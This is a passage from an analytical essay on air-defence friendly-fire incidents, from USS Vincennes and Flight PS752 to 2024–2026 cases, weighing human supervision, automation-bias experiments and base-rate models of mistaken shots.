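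Believing that all the jets had landed was worse still, because it removes the 900 friendly aircraft from the calculation, and then anything approaching looks like an attack whatever the state of IFF. The investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The two false beliefs reinforced each other, because the apparent absence of friendly signals seemed to confirm that no friendly aircraft were still in the air.

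The jets' course also made them harder to tell from missiles, because an aircraft landing on a carrier descends towards it, much as an attacking missile might. The Tornado that a Patriot shot down was also descending towards its base. Speed might have distinguished the jets from missiles, since a Super Hornet about to land flies at roughly 140 knots, a quarter of the speed of a Houthi cruise missile, but it is unclear how far each jet had slowed by the time *Gettysburg* fired.

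### The finding against the captain

According to The War Zone, the investigators found that the equipment faults did not excuse the captain, and that firing was the wrong decision given everything he could have known. He had low awareness of the situation, and the people in his control room could not help him regain it. He had also been in a position to understand and address both the faults and his crew's weaknesses. The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025, though the public report does not name him.

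The blame went further than the captain. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports a finding that watch teams across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. They failed to give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Investigators also thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. That was a lot to expect, since he had about a minute to learn of the first launch, understand it and get an order through. Expecting an order to hold fire within five minutes was much more reasonable. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted he had not properly assessed the risk that had built up in the group.

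The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, although the full report discusses both at length. A reader of the summary alone would conclude that the crew had reliable equipment and used it badly.

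There is still a good argument for stressing the human failures. Officers told reporters that the IFF fault affected other warships, and more than 30 had taken part in the recent fighting. If the fault alone led crews to shoot down friendly jets, there should have been more such cases. *Gettysburg* had both the fault and a crew that had hardly worked with the carrier and had lost count of the aircraft in the air.

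Hodges could choose whether to fire, unlike the Patriot operators near Karbala, whose battery launched by itself after a change of setting. But his order could add protection only if he had some evidence besides the identities on the display. The label "unknown" meant that no friendly identification had reached the track. His team read it as information about the aircraft, but it was at least as much information about the ship's own receivers and software. A captain can ask why a track is labelled "unknown", which a doctrine statement cannot do, but he has to know to ask. The captain of *Vincennes* also gave the order himself in 1988, after his crew had misidentified the aircraft.

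### The repairs

By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shoot-down. A senior officer said that manufacturers were fixing the IFF problem across the fleet and that the wider effort to clear old software faults was still under way. The Navy's surface-warfare training organisation had also begun 15 new initiatives. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

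Better software should reduce the number of friendly jets that appear as unknown. The next watch team will still depend on sailors to report faulty equipment and on commanders to pass the reports on. Some of the crew on *Gettysburg* had known of IFF problems for weeks, but the information had not reached the people on duty. Better software also does not give a cruiser more time to practise with its carrier. A strike group official told investigators that the ships had practised together for two days before the deployment, going through a list of tasks with no chance to try again when something did not work.

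Outsiders can check little of this, because the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions and all of the disciplinary measures. The aircrew's accounts reached social media in early 2025. According to the investigation, the aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be acting to prevent a repeat.

### The German frigate Hessen

In late February 2024, ten months before *Gettysburg*'s mistake, the German frigate *Hessen* fired two SM-2 missiles at an unidentified drone in the same sea. The drone was an American MQ-9 Reaper, and working IFF equipment would not have helped the frigate. Both missiles missed. DW cites a report in *Der Spiegel* that they fell into the sea because of a technical defect.

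The Reaper was flying with its transponder off, on a separate counter-terrorism mission, according to The War Zone's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones*. It would not have answered an IFF query, however well the ship's equipment worked. *Hessen*'s crew fired only after asking allied forces nearby about the drone, according to Navy Times' *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German Navy frigate* (2024). The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said the attempts to identify it had been unsuccessful.

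Part of the reason was organisational. *Hessen* belonged to a new European Union mission, which was outside the command and communications structure of the American-led naval operation there, according to The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone*. The Reaper was on a third, separate mission. Several allied forces were therefore using the same airspace, and *Hessen* could not use its normal channels to reach the people who knew whose drone it was. marineforum, a German naval magazine, calls the drone "unregistered", which suggests that nobody had told the frigate's mission about the flight.

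*Hessen*'s crew did better than *Gettysburg*'s in one respect, because they recognised that they had not identified the aircraft and tried to do so. They had more time to ask, since a Reaper cruises at about 370 km/h, roughly a third of the speed of a Houthi cruise missile. But when their inquiry failed, they acted much as if it had shown the drone to be hostile. A German defence ministry spokesman said it became clear only in hindsight that the drone was not hostile. That is true, but the crew knew before firing that they had not ruled out that possibility. If *Der Spiegel* is right, only the defect in the missiles kept the United States from losing an aircraft to an ally. The frigate shot down two Houthi drones soon afterwards.

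The useful remedies for *Hessen* would have been a shared record of allied flights and a contact who could answer within a few minutes. A military may have good reason to fly a drone with its transponder off, since a reply can reveal the aircraft to others. But it then has to tell friendly air defences about the flight another way, or accept that one of them may fire on it.

### Tower 22

Doubt about an aircraft's identity can also stop a defender from firing. On 28 January 2024 an attack drone launched by an Iran-backed militia hit Tower 22, a small American base in north-eastern Jordan, killing three US soldiers and injuring more than 40. Within two days, unnamed US officials told reporters that the drone had arrived at about the same time as an American drone returning to the base, and that the defenders might have confused the two.

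If so, the crew made the reverse of *Gettysburg*'s mistake. They expected a friendly aircraft and may have taken the drone for one, whereas the cruiser's team expected none and mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. Other officials soon gave a different explanation, that the drone had flown too low for the base's sensors to detect. If the defenders saw the drone and took it for their own, they needed better identification and a reliable schedule of returning flights. If they never saw it, they instead needed sensors that could detect a small aircraft near the ground.

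The story of mistaken identity spread widely, but it came from early accounts by anonymous officials, not from an inquiry. It is weak evidence that confusion over the drone led to the three soldiers' deaths, and a poor reason to loosen the conditions for firing at drones near American bases. Looser conditions would not have stopped a drone that nobody had detected, and they would have put every returning American drone at greater risk.

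## What human supervisors prevent and what they get wrong

A human order does not always prevent a mistaken firing. People ordered the shots from *Gettysburg* and *Hessen*, and a Patriot crew decided to fire at the Tornado. People have also held back, as the crew of the destroyer *Coontz* did when an Iraqi jet approached it in 1987. How much a supervisor helps depends on what they can find out in the time left and whether anyone checks.

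### Four steps and the time they take

To stop a wrong shot, a supervisor has to notice the track, understand how the system has classified it, find a reason to doubt the classification, and override it. The table gives rough estimates for a trained person at a working console.

| Step | What the person has to do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Turn from other work to this track | 2–5 s |
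| Understand | Read its height, speed, course and label | 7–15 s |
| Doubt, alone | Check the label against other data on the same console | 5–10 s |
| Doubt, with help | Ask another crew, ship or headquarters | 20–60 s |
| Override | Press a key, or give an order that someone else carries out | 2–5 s |

A check at the supervisor's own console therefore takes about 16 to 35 seconds in all, and a check with someone else takes about 31 to 85. No one has measured the whole sequence in combat. The lowest figure for understanding comes from experiments that gave people seven or ten seconds to tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one.

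A subsonic cruise missile takes 50 seconds to come from the horizon to eight miles out. The interceptor's flight uses nearly 20 of those seconds, which leaves about 30 for everything else. A supervisor could check the console in that time but could hardly call another ship. Against a missile three times as fast, the interceptor would have to launch before anyone understood what was happening.

Aircraft usually allow more time, because they fly higher and radar detects them much further away. The crew of *Vincennes* had seven minutes.

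### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The Airbus, on a scheduled flight to Dubai, was 27 minutes late. The cruiser shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988).

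| Time (UTC) | Distance, nautical miles | Height on the tapes, feet | What happened on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Taking off | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF code, and the crew relabel the track an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its commander that it will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
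| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterwards a petty officer begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The ship launches its missiles |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

The misidentification of the airliner as an F-14 began at an identification friend or foe (IFF) console. The operator selected the airliner's track at take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the console stayed set to receive replies from near the airport until someone changed the setting by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The reply contained a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Aegis never linked that code to the airliner and recorded only the airliner's civilian code.

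Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a sailor who looked for the flight in the published schedule but didn't find it, partly because the control room was dark, the flight was late and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. When an officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement, but the suggestion had no further effect.

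The crew also took the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility, but silence was poor evidence against an airliner. More than half of the warnings to Flight 655 went out on a military frequency that airliners do not use, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to listen to the civilian one. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, although airliners made more than a thousand flights a week over the Gulf. Anyone used to that pattern would expect a challenged aircraft to be military.

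### The height reports

The airliner climbed throughout its flight. The petty officer who reported that it was descending had the correct height on his own console, and three others in the control room also thought it was descending. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is already convinced of an attack may unconsciously distort the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also considered a simpler mistake, that the man called out falling distances and others heard them as heights, but the inquiry could not determine which explanation was right.

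The captain, Will Rogers, could not see the aircraft's height on the large screens because Aegis did not display it there. He relied on his air-defence adviser, who had the correct height on his console but did not look at it. The adviser told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". In the table's terms, he skipped the step of doubting alone, which would have taken a few seconds.

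Rogers had less time than the seven minutes available to the ship. He became aware of the aircraft as a possible threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and most of his attention stayed on the gunboats. A jammed gun had forced the ship into a hard turn at 30 knots, which threw books and equipment around the control room. He decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that the aircraft was descending.

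Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that one more fact would have changed the outcome, since an attacker could also have struck from 13,000 feet. Crowe is right that height alone could not rule out an attack, but a steady climb along an airway, with a civilian code, is much more reassuring than a dive. The captain had also let the aircraft come closer than 20 miles because he was not yet sure.

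The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, offers the best comparison. Its captain had heard *Vincennes* call the aircraft an F-14, but judged it no threat because its course would take it past his ship, it was not using a fighter's radar, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and nothing like this had proved dangerous before. None of these reasons depended on knowing whose aircraft it was. Some of his crew had recognised it as a regular flight, which sailors called the Haj flight. *Vincennes* had taken command of *Sides* three minutes before firing, so Rogers could have asked for a second opinion. The judgement was easier on *Sides*, which was not fighting gunboats and did not have an aircraft heading straight for it.

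### Whether the machine would have done better

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, go further, writing that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The inquiry does not support that claim. Aegis's data contained evidence that the aircraft was an airliner, but people had to draw that conclusion. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another.

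Whether an automatic rule would have fired on Flight 655 depends on how it was written. The track was first labelled "unknown, assumed enemy", and the aircraft was approaching without answering warnings. A rule to fire at such tracks within 20 miles would have launched about a minute and a half before Rogers did. A rule limited to fast objects just above the waves would have ignored an airliner at 13,000 feet. The automatic setting that Aegis crews reserve for cruise missiles would probably have spared Flight 655 because its list of targets is narrow, not because it could recognise an airliner.

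### Flight PS752, 8 January 2020

Iran's air defences were on alert, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, when a missile unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* identifies the launcher as a Tor-M1, a short-range missile vehicle with its own radar. *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), by Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, traces the shooting to four failures, each of which should have been recoverable.

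After the unit moved, its crew did not correctly realign the system with north, so every bearing on the operator's screen was wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was coming from the airport, to the south-east, but appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:43:56 | The operator detects the aircraft |
| 02:44:21 | He tries to report it to the coordination centre; the message does not get through |
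| 02:44:41 | He fires the first missile |
| 02:44:59 | The missile explodes near the aircraft, whose radio signals stop |
| 02:45:11 | He fires the second missile |
| 02:48:23 | The aircraft crashes |

These times are accurate to within about three seconds. The operator had 45 seconds from detection to launch and spent 20 of them without an answer. He had no standing authority to fire, and his orders forbade it if he could not reach the centre, but he fired anyway.

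A machine that could launch only on an electronic release from the centre would have held fire here, because the link had failed. The same restriction would let an enemy attack the unit freely by jamming the link. That risk looks worth accepting for a battery that defends a capital next to an international airport, with airliners taking off, but it may not be for a lone battery under direct missile attack.

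The misalignment only partly explains the mistake. A 107-degree rotation changes the direction a target appears to come from, but not its height, speed or distance. If his equipment displayed those values clearly, the operator could still have seen that the object was a large aircraft climbing away from the ground.

*Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, by a Canadian government team, also objects that a working launcher of this type should let a properly trained operator tell a cruise missile from a large airliner. The unit had very likely been in contact with its commanders about earlier departures several times that morning, so they should have noticed that its bearings were wrong. Another part of the analysis, *Command and Control Failures*, notes that the military coordination centre had the civilian flight data, and that Iran gave no evidence of whether the missile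 unit received it. The centre had cleared PS752 to start its engines about 20 minutes before it was shot down.

Both accounts have weaknesses as evidence. The Iranian investigators depended on a military that had an interest in blaming one man, and their report describes his actions in detail but barely covers those of his superiors. The Canadian team reasoned from standard practice and partial information. Their conclusions are compatible, though. One operator made the final decision, and the organisation around him had left him with a mistaken view of the situation and no one to consult.

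### The losses of 2026

During the war between the United States and Iran, American forces have lost at least four jets to their own side or to an ally. Officials have confirmed only part of what happened in each case.

| Loss | Officially confirmed | Reported, not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2 March local time | Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake; Kuwait acknowledged it; all six crew survived | A Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired |
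| One F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, 4 December | The pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" and is in good condition | American forces fired on the jet |

CENTCOM's statement on the F-15Es puts the loss at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time, just after 7 a.m. in Kuwait, in daylight. If the report that a fighter pilot shot them down is right, the pilot attacked three friendly jets in turn, possibly with a chance to look at them. That would be strong evidence against relying on direct human control. But nine months later, the Associated Press still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

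The F-16 crashed after Iranian drones and missiles had threatened shipping and American forces in the area. Iranian officials said early on that another US aircraft had hit it, and an unnamed US official later told Toropin that American forces had fired on it. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that it is unclear whether anything struck the jet. CENTCOM calls its finding preliminary and has not identified the other aircraft or its weapon. On 6 December the Pentagon replaced the official term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", Xinhua reports in *U.S. F-16 jet downed after being mistakenly targeted* (2026).

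Until the investigations are published, both cases show only that misidentification is still common enough to cause the loss of jets in crowded airspace. They are not yet evidence for or against automatic fire.

### What experiments have measured

Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. An operator with this bias may fire at a friendly jet because the system has mislabelled it as hostile. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable, and it may lead an operator to ignore a correct warning and let a missile through.

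*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the suggestion was right.

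People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 19 per cent among those least familiar with AI, 29 per cent among the moderately familiar and 22 per cent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. Describing the adviser as thoroughly tested raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points.

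A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, however. Many of the suggestions were right, and in practice participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with 2.5 for guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The experiment therefore measures reliance better than it measures bias.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of rounds, against 23 per cent for the public. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, the public followed wrong advice 9 per cent of the time. Cadets did so less than half as often, according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*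 (2026). Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between them.

The training that Defense One's headline credits was not assigned at random, so other differences between the cadets and the public could explain the result. The cadets identified 77 per cent of practice aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the public, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves need less help, whatever they have learned about AI. The cadets also took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022. Horowitz told Defense One that cadets are probably not representative of the military.

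That confound still matters for air defence, because a supervisor who can identify a target unaided is harder to mislead. Hawley found that Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to trust the computer, and they got little practice at judging tracks themselves.

*Black Box Warfare*, published in July 2026 in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, participants tended to distrust the system's recommendations, especially when a strike might kill many bystanders, and explaining the recommendations reduced this distrust. Experiments described by the Australian Army Research Centre found that AI advice made no detectable difference to decisions, apparently because participants trusted what they could see for themselves.

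Those results may not carry over to self-defence. An officer who doubts a proposed strike can usually refuse it safely, but a crew that holds fire because it doubts a missile warning may be killed. Patriot and Aegis operators also cannot check the target by eye, and nearly everything they know about it comes from the same equipment that classified it.

Research on flight crews comes closer to control-room conditions. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes a comparison in which crews with automated cues made errors by following wrong cues, and crews with a paper checklist made the same errors less often. The crews with automated cues also talked to each other less before deciding. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a finding that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Crews are therefore least likely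 to catch a rare mistake by a defence system that has been right for months. None of these experiments put participants in fear of dying, so they show little about how panic would change the error rates.

### How much protection a person adds

The best argument for human control comes from the times supervisors held fire. In the month before Flight 655 was shot down, 150 challenges to aircraft ended without a shoot-down, although most of the aircraft were Iranian and military. A rule to fire at anything hostile that came close could have killed several crews. Inquiries examine disasters and rarely look at a captain's correct decision to wait, so the published cases make supervisors look worse than they are.

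The opposing argument is that danger impairs a supervisor's judgement, so adding a person to a bad arrangement adds another way for it to fail. Aegis measured the airliner's height correctly while frightened people misreported it, and the Iranian operator broke a rule that software could have enforced. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues more generally that the main risk lies in how people use military AI and over-rely on it.

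The cases support human control over fire at aircraft, but only where someone has the means and the duty to check. The *Vincennes* crew had the means but skipped the check. After the inquiry, Crowe proposed that a named officer confirm any important report, such as a descent, that reaches the captain just before firing. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing height on the large screens and making the IFF console follow the selected track. These changes would make checking quicker. The Tor unit would have needed a working communications link and a second person to compare its bearings with known departures.

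A person can do little in the last seconds of a fast missile attack, and the useful supervision happens earlier. Someone has to align the radar, load the IFF codes, find out who is flying and decide when to switch automatic mode on or off. On the morning *Vincennes* fired at Flight 655, its one working Phalanx was in automatic mode with a hold-fire order set, which kept the gun ready but prevented it from shooting.

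The time before a second shot, whether at the same aircraft or another one nearby, gives the supervisor another chance to catch a mistake. The Iranian operator had 30 seconds between his missiles, and his target stopped sending radio signals after the first. *Gettysburg*'s crew had about a minute. Neither used the time to reconsider. Requiring a check before firing again would add little risk against one slow aircraft, but the delay could lead to the loss of the ship during a missile salvo.

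## How often mistaken firings should be expected

The 2003 invasion of Iraq provides the best public figures for estimating the risk to friendly aircraft that commanders accept when they give standing authority to fire. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft), according to the Defense Science Board. In the same weeks, US Patriot batteries made 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly jets that their computers had misidentified as missiles.

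The Patriots therefore shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, which gave a pilot who flew 40 missions in that war about a 1 in 500 chance of losing the jet to a Patriot. Yet 18 per cent of Patriot engagements were mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft. The two rates differ so much because there were thousands of friendly flights for every missile. Hawley reports that the 18 per cent rate, which he calls unacceptable, prompted the Army to ask for his study of Patriot crews.

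### Rare threats among many friends

Let F be the number of friendly flights and f the chance that the defence fires on any one of them. Let E be the number of enemy missiles and d the chance that the defence engages any one of those. The defence will then fire about fF mistaken shots and dE correct ones, so

share of wrong shots = fF / (fF + dE)

In 2003, f was 1 in 20,500 and F was 41,000, which gives two mistaken shots. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, so d was 1 and the mistaken share was 2 / (2 + 9), or 18 per cent. The table changes one value at a time.

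| Case | Friendly aircraft fired on | Missiles engaged | Share of wrong shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2003 | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| f is ten times lower | 0.2 | 9 | 2% |
| 900 missiles instead of nine | 2 | 900 | 0.2% |
| Half as many friendly flights near the batteries | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| No missiles at all | 2 | 0 | 100% |

With 900 incoming missiles, the share of wrong shots falls to a fraction of a per cent, but the batteries are no better at recognising friends and still shoot down two jets. A low share can therefore reflect a heavy attack rather than a careful defence, so estimating how many aircrew will die requires fF instead.

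The fourth case resembles a Defense Science Board recommendation to create safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. These would reduce F if they kept returning jets away from the batteries, or f if crews knew to expect friendly aircraft in the corridors.

The last case applies to Tehran on the morning of Flight PS752. Iran's air defenders were waiting for American missiles that never came, so any shot they fired would be a mistake. The value of d matters much less. If the Patriots had engaged only 90 per cent of the missiles in 2003, the share of wrong shots would have risen from 18 to 20 per cent.

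### Two accidents are a small sample

Chance could easily have produced no accidents or five instead of two. If accidents happened at random and at a steady rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average is about 0.24 to 7.2 accidents in a war of that size, or one per 170,000 sorties to one per 5,700. The 95 per cent interval for the share of wrong shots is 2 to 52 per cent.

Mistakes may also be better measured per observation by a Patriot battery than per sortie, because one flight could pass several of the roughly 60 American and allied batteries that took part. The Defense Science Board put the number of times a Patriot could have observed a friendly aircraft "in the millions". If each of the 60 batteries had seen every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations and one mistake in every 1.2 million. With twice as many batteries, the expected number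 of accidents would double in a forecast based on observations but stay the same in one based on sorties.

One of the two accidents may not fit the formula if Hawley's later account of a false missile track near Karbala is right. The number of false tracks depends on how many radars are running, where and for how long. In that case, the number of friendly flights affects only the chance that a jet is close enough for the interceptor to find.

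Testing cannot establish the rate either. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it had fallen tenfold, to one in 205,000, the services would need about 615,000 flights past the batteries without an accident, roughly fifteen times the number flown in the 2003 invasion. Exercises can still reveal faults, as they did with Patriot's misclassified tracks and with IFF, but an exercise without errors is weak evidence that a rare fault has gone.

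### Choosing how easily to fire

Demanding stronger evidence before firing lowers d as well as f. Crews and commanders adjust how much evidence is required by changing the criteria for classifying a track, the weapon's mode, and the rules on who must approve a shot.

Suppose the evidence on a track is L times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. Since there are F/E friendly flights for every missile, firing does less harm on average than holding fire only if

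L > (F / E) × (cost of a mistaken shot / cost of a missed missile)

In 2003 there were about 4,600 friendly flights for each missile the Patriots engaged. If shooting down a friendly jet were as bad as letting a missile through, a crew should have fired only on evidence more than 4,600 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly jet. If there had been 900 missiles instead of about nine, with the same number of flights, 46 times as likely would have been enough.

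The harm done by each kind of error matters as much as the numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft. If missing a missile is 100 times as harmful as a mistaken shot, as the MIT lecture slides on Patriot roughly imply, the strength of evidence required to fire in 2003 drops to 46 to 1. Against 900 missiles it drops below 1 to 1, so the battery should fire even at a track that looks slightly more like a friend. Few air forces would fly under that rule. The 100-to-1 estimate fits a chemical warhead falling on a city, which commanders feared in 2003, much better than an ordinary warhead falling near an airfield. Mistakenly shooting down an airliner kills hundreds of people, which can be worse than missing a missile.

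A simple model shows how lowering the firing threshold affects both errors, firing at friendly aircraft and failing to fire at missiles. Suppose the computer gives every track a threat score, and the weapon fires at anything above a set score. Friendly aircraft score 0 on average and missiles score 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table assumes 41,000 friendly flights.

| Fires above a score of | Friendly aircraft fired on | Missiles missed out of 9 | Missiles missed out of 900 |
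|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 55 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 9.5 | 0.06 | 6 |
| 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 5.0 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 143 |

If firing on a friendly jet counts as much as missing a missile, the best setting in the table is 3.5 for a heavy attack of 900 missiles and 4.5 for an attack of nine. A battery that used 3.5 against nine missiles would fire on nine or ten friendly aircraft to stop, on average, half a missile more, so more than half of its shots would be mistaken. Using 4.5 in the heavy attack would let 60 missiles through instead of six. In effect, the Defense Science Board criticised the Army for using a heavy-attack setting in 2003.

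A jet with a dead transponder, or a phantom track, can look as threatening as a real missile. When that happens, no sensible setting would prevent the weapon from firing.

Israel's 2018 decision to make Iron Dome more sensitive is easier to defend on this reasoning, because a mistaken shot by Iron Dome normally costs money, while a missed rocket can kill people.

### How the right setting changes during a war

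The ratio of friends to threats can change within days. The American air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and averaged roughly 400 combat flights a day over its first month. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 11,000 flights by 28 March, and Kurdistan24's *12,300 Targets Struck, 13,000 Combat Flights in One Month of Iran Campaign* (2026) gives a later total of 13,000. *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), a running account from the Washington think tank JINSA, reports more than 8,500 Israeli sorties by 10 April, or about 200 a day.

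According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, and launches then fell sharply. Cicurel and colleagues count about 5,156 drones, 2,181 ballistic missiles and 59 cruise missiles by 10 April. If American and Israeli flights were spread evenly over time, there was about one for each Iranian weapon in the first four days and between four and five for each one afterwards.

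Both ratios are far below the 4,600 of 2003, although that figure counts only the ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. A loose trigger was therefore much easier to justify in March 2026 than it had been in Iraq. After the ceasefire took effect in April, launches fell to a few while American aircraft kept flying, so the same trigger would soon have been too loose. Commanders also have to choose the setting before they know how many missiles will come. They are likely to leave it loose for too long, because a missile that gets through does visible damage, while the risk to friendly jets goes unnoticed until a battery hits one.

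Iran also sent crewed aircraft, and by 3 March Qatar had reported intercepting two Iranian Su-24 bombers, according to Reuters (2026). A Gulf crew in 2026 therefore could not safely assume that almost any jet was friendly, an assumption that would rarely have been wrong for a battery in 2003.

### Counts from the Red Sea, Ukraine and the Iran war

Later wars provide far more engagements than 2003 but poorer records of mistakes.

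| Defender | Friendly aircraft fired on | Threats | Share of wrong shots | Friendly flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriots, Iraq 2003 | 2 | 9 engaged | 18% | 41,000 |
| US Navy, Red Sea, October 2023 to December 2024 | 2 reported | More than 200 attempted attacks | About 1% | No figure |
| US Army, Iran war, 2026 | None reported | More than 1,200 engaged | Up to about 0.25% | 13,000 US combat flights in the first month |
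| Kuwait, to about the end of March 2026 | 3 | 925 intercepted | 0.3% | No figure |
| Ukraine | No figure | Several hundred on the heaviest days | Unknown | No figure |

The Red Sea figure comes from a chart in the Navy's investigation of the *Gettysburg* shoot-down, which, according to Air Force Times, shows more than 200 Houthi attempts to engage Navy ships and aircraft since October 2023. An attempt may involve one drone or a dozen missiles, and ships did not have to shoot at every one, so 1 per cent is only a rough guide. A rate based on a small count can be very misleading, as with the German frigate *Hessen*, which made one mistake in three engagements.

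On the Iran war, The War Zone quotes General John Rafferty, head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, as saying that Army units engaged 125 ballistic missiles during the 12-day war of June 2025 and more than 1,200 missiles and drones in Epic Fury. These figures exclude engagements by the Navy, the Air Force and allies. Toropin's list of recent friendly-fire losses in the region includes no aircraft shot down by a US Army battery.

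A clean record in Epic Fury is weak evidence that the Army has fixed the problems of 2003, because it would not have been surprising without any improvement. At the 2003 rate, 13,000 flights would produce 0.6 accidents on average, and about half of such campaigns would have none. Adding the 8,500 Israeli sorties raises the average to about one and lowers the chance of a clean record to about a third. Even with the batteries of 2003, the expected share of wrong shots would have fallen below 0.1 per cent, because more than 1,200 threats were engaged.

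Friendly fire in Kuwait brought down three American F-15Es on the third day of the war. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Kuwait had intercepted 97 ballistic missiles and 283 drones by around then, so mistaken shoot-downs made up 0.8 per cent of the total. By about the end of the month, Kuwait had intercepted 309 missiles and 616 drones, according to TRT World, and the same three losses made up only 0.3 per cent because Iran had kept firing.

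The loss rate for the F-15Es also depends on whether aircraft or incidents are counted. Three aircraft in 13,000 American combat flights is one per 4,300, nearly five times the 2003 rate of two in 41,000. But all three were lost in a single incident, probably because of a single misidentification, and one incident per 13,000 flights is much closer to the 2003 rate. Neither figure is a fair measure of Kuwait's defences, because many of those flights never came near Kuwait.

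CSIS reports that Russia has routinely launched up to 700 missiles and drones at Ukraine in a day, and that Ukraine's best interception rates are similar to the 80 to 90 per cent that some Gulf states report. At those rates, Ukraine would intercept roughly 600 on a day with 700 launches. If it also shot down one of its own aircraft on every such day, mistakes would still make up less than 0.2 per cent of its shoot-downs. CSIS doesn't give a count of Ukrainian aircraft lost this way, so the rate of mistakes can't be estimated from its interception figures.

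### Why the totals disagree

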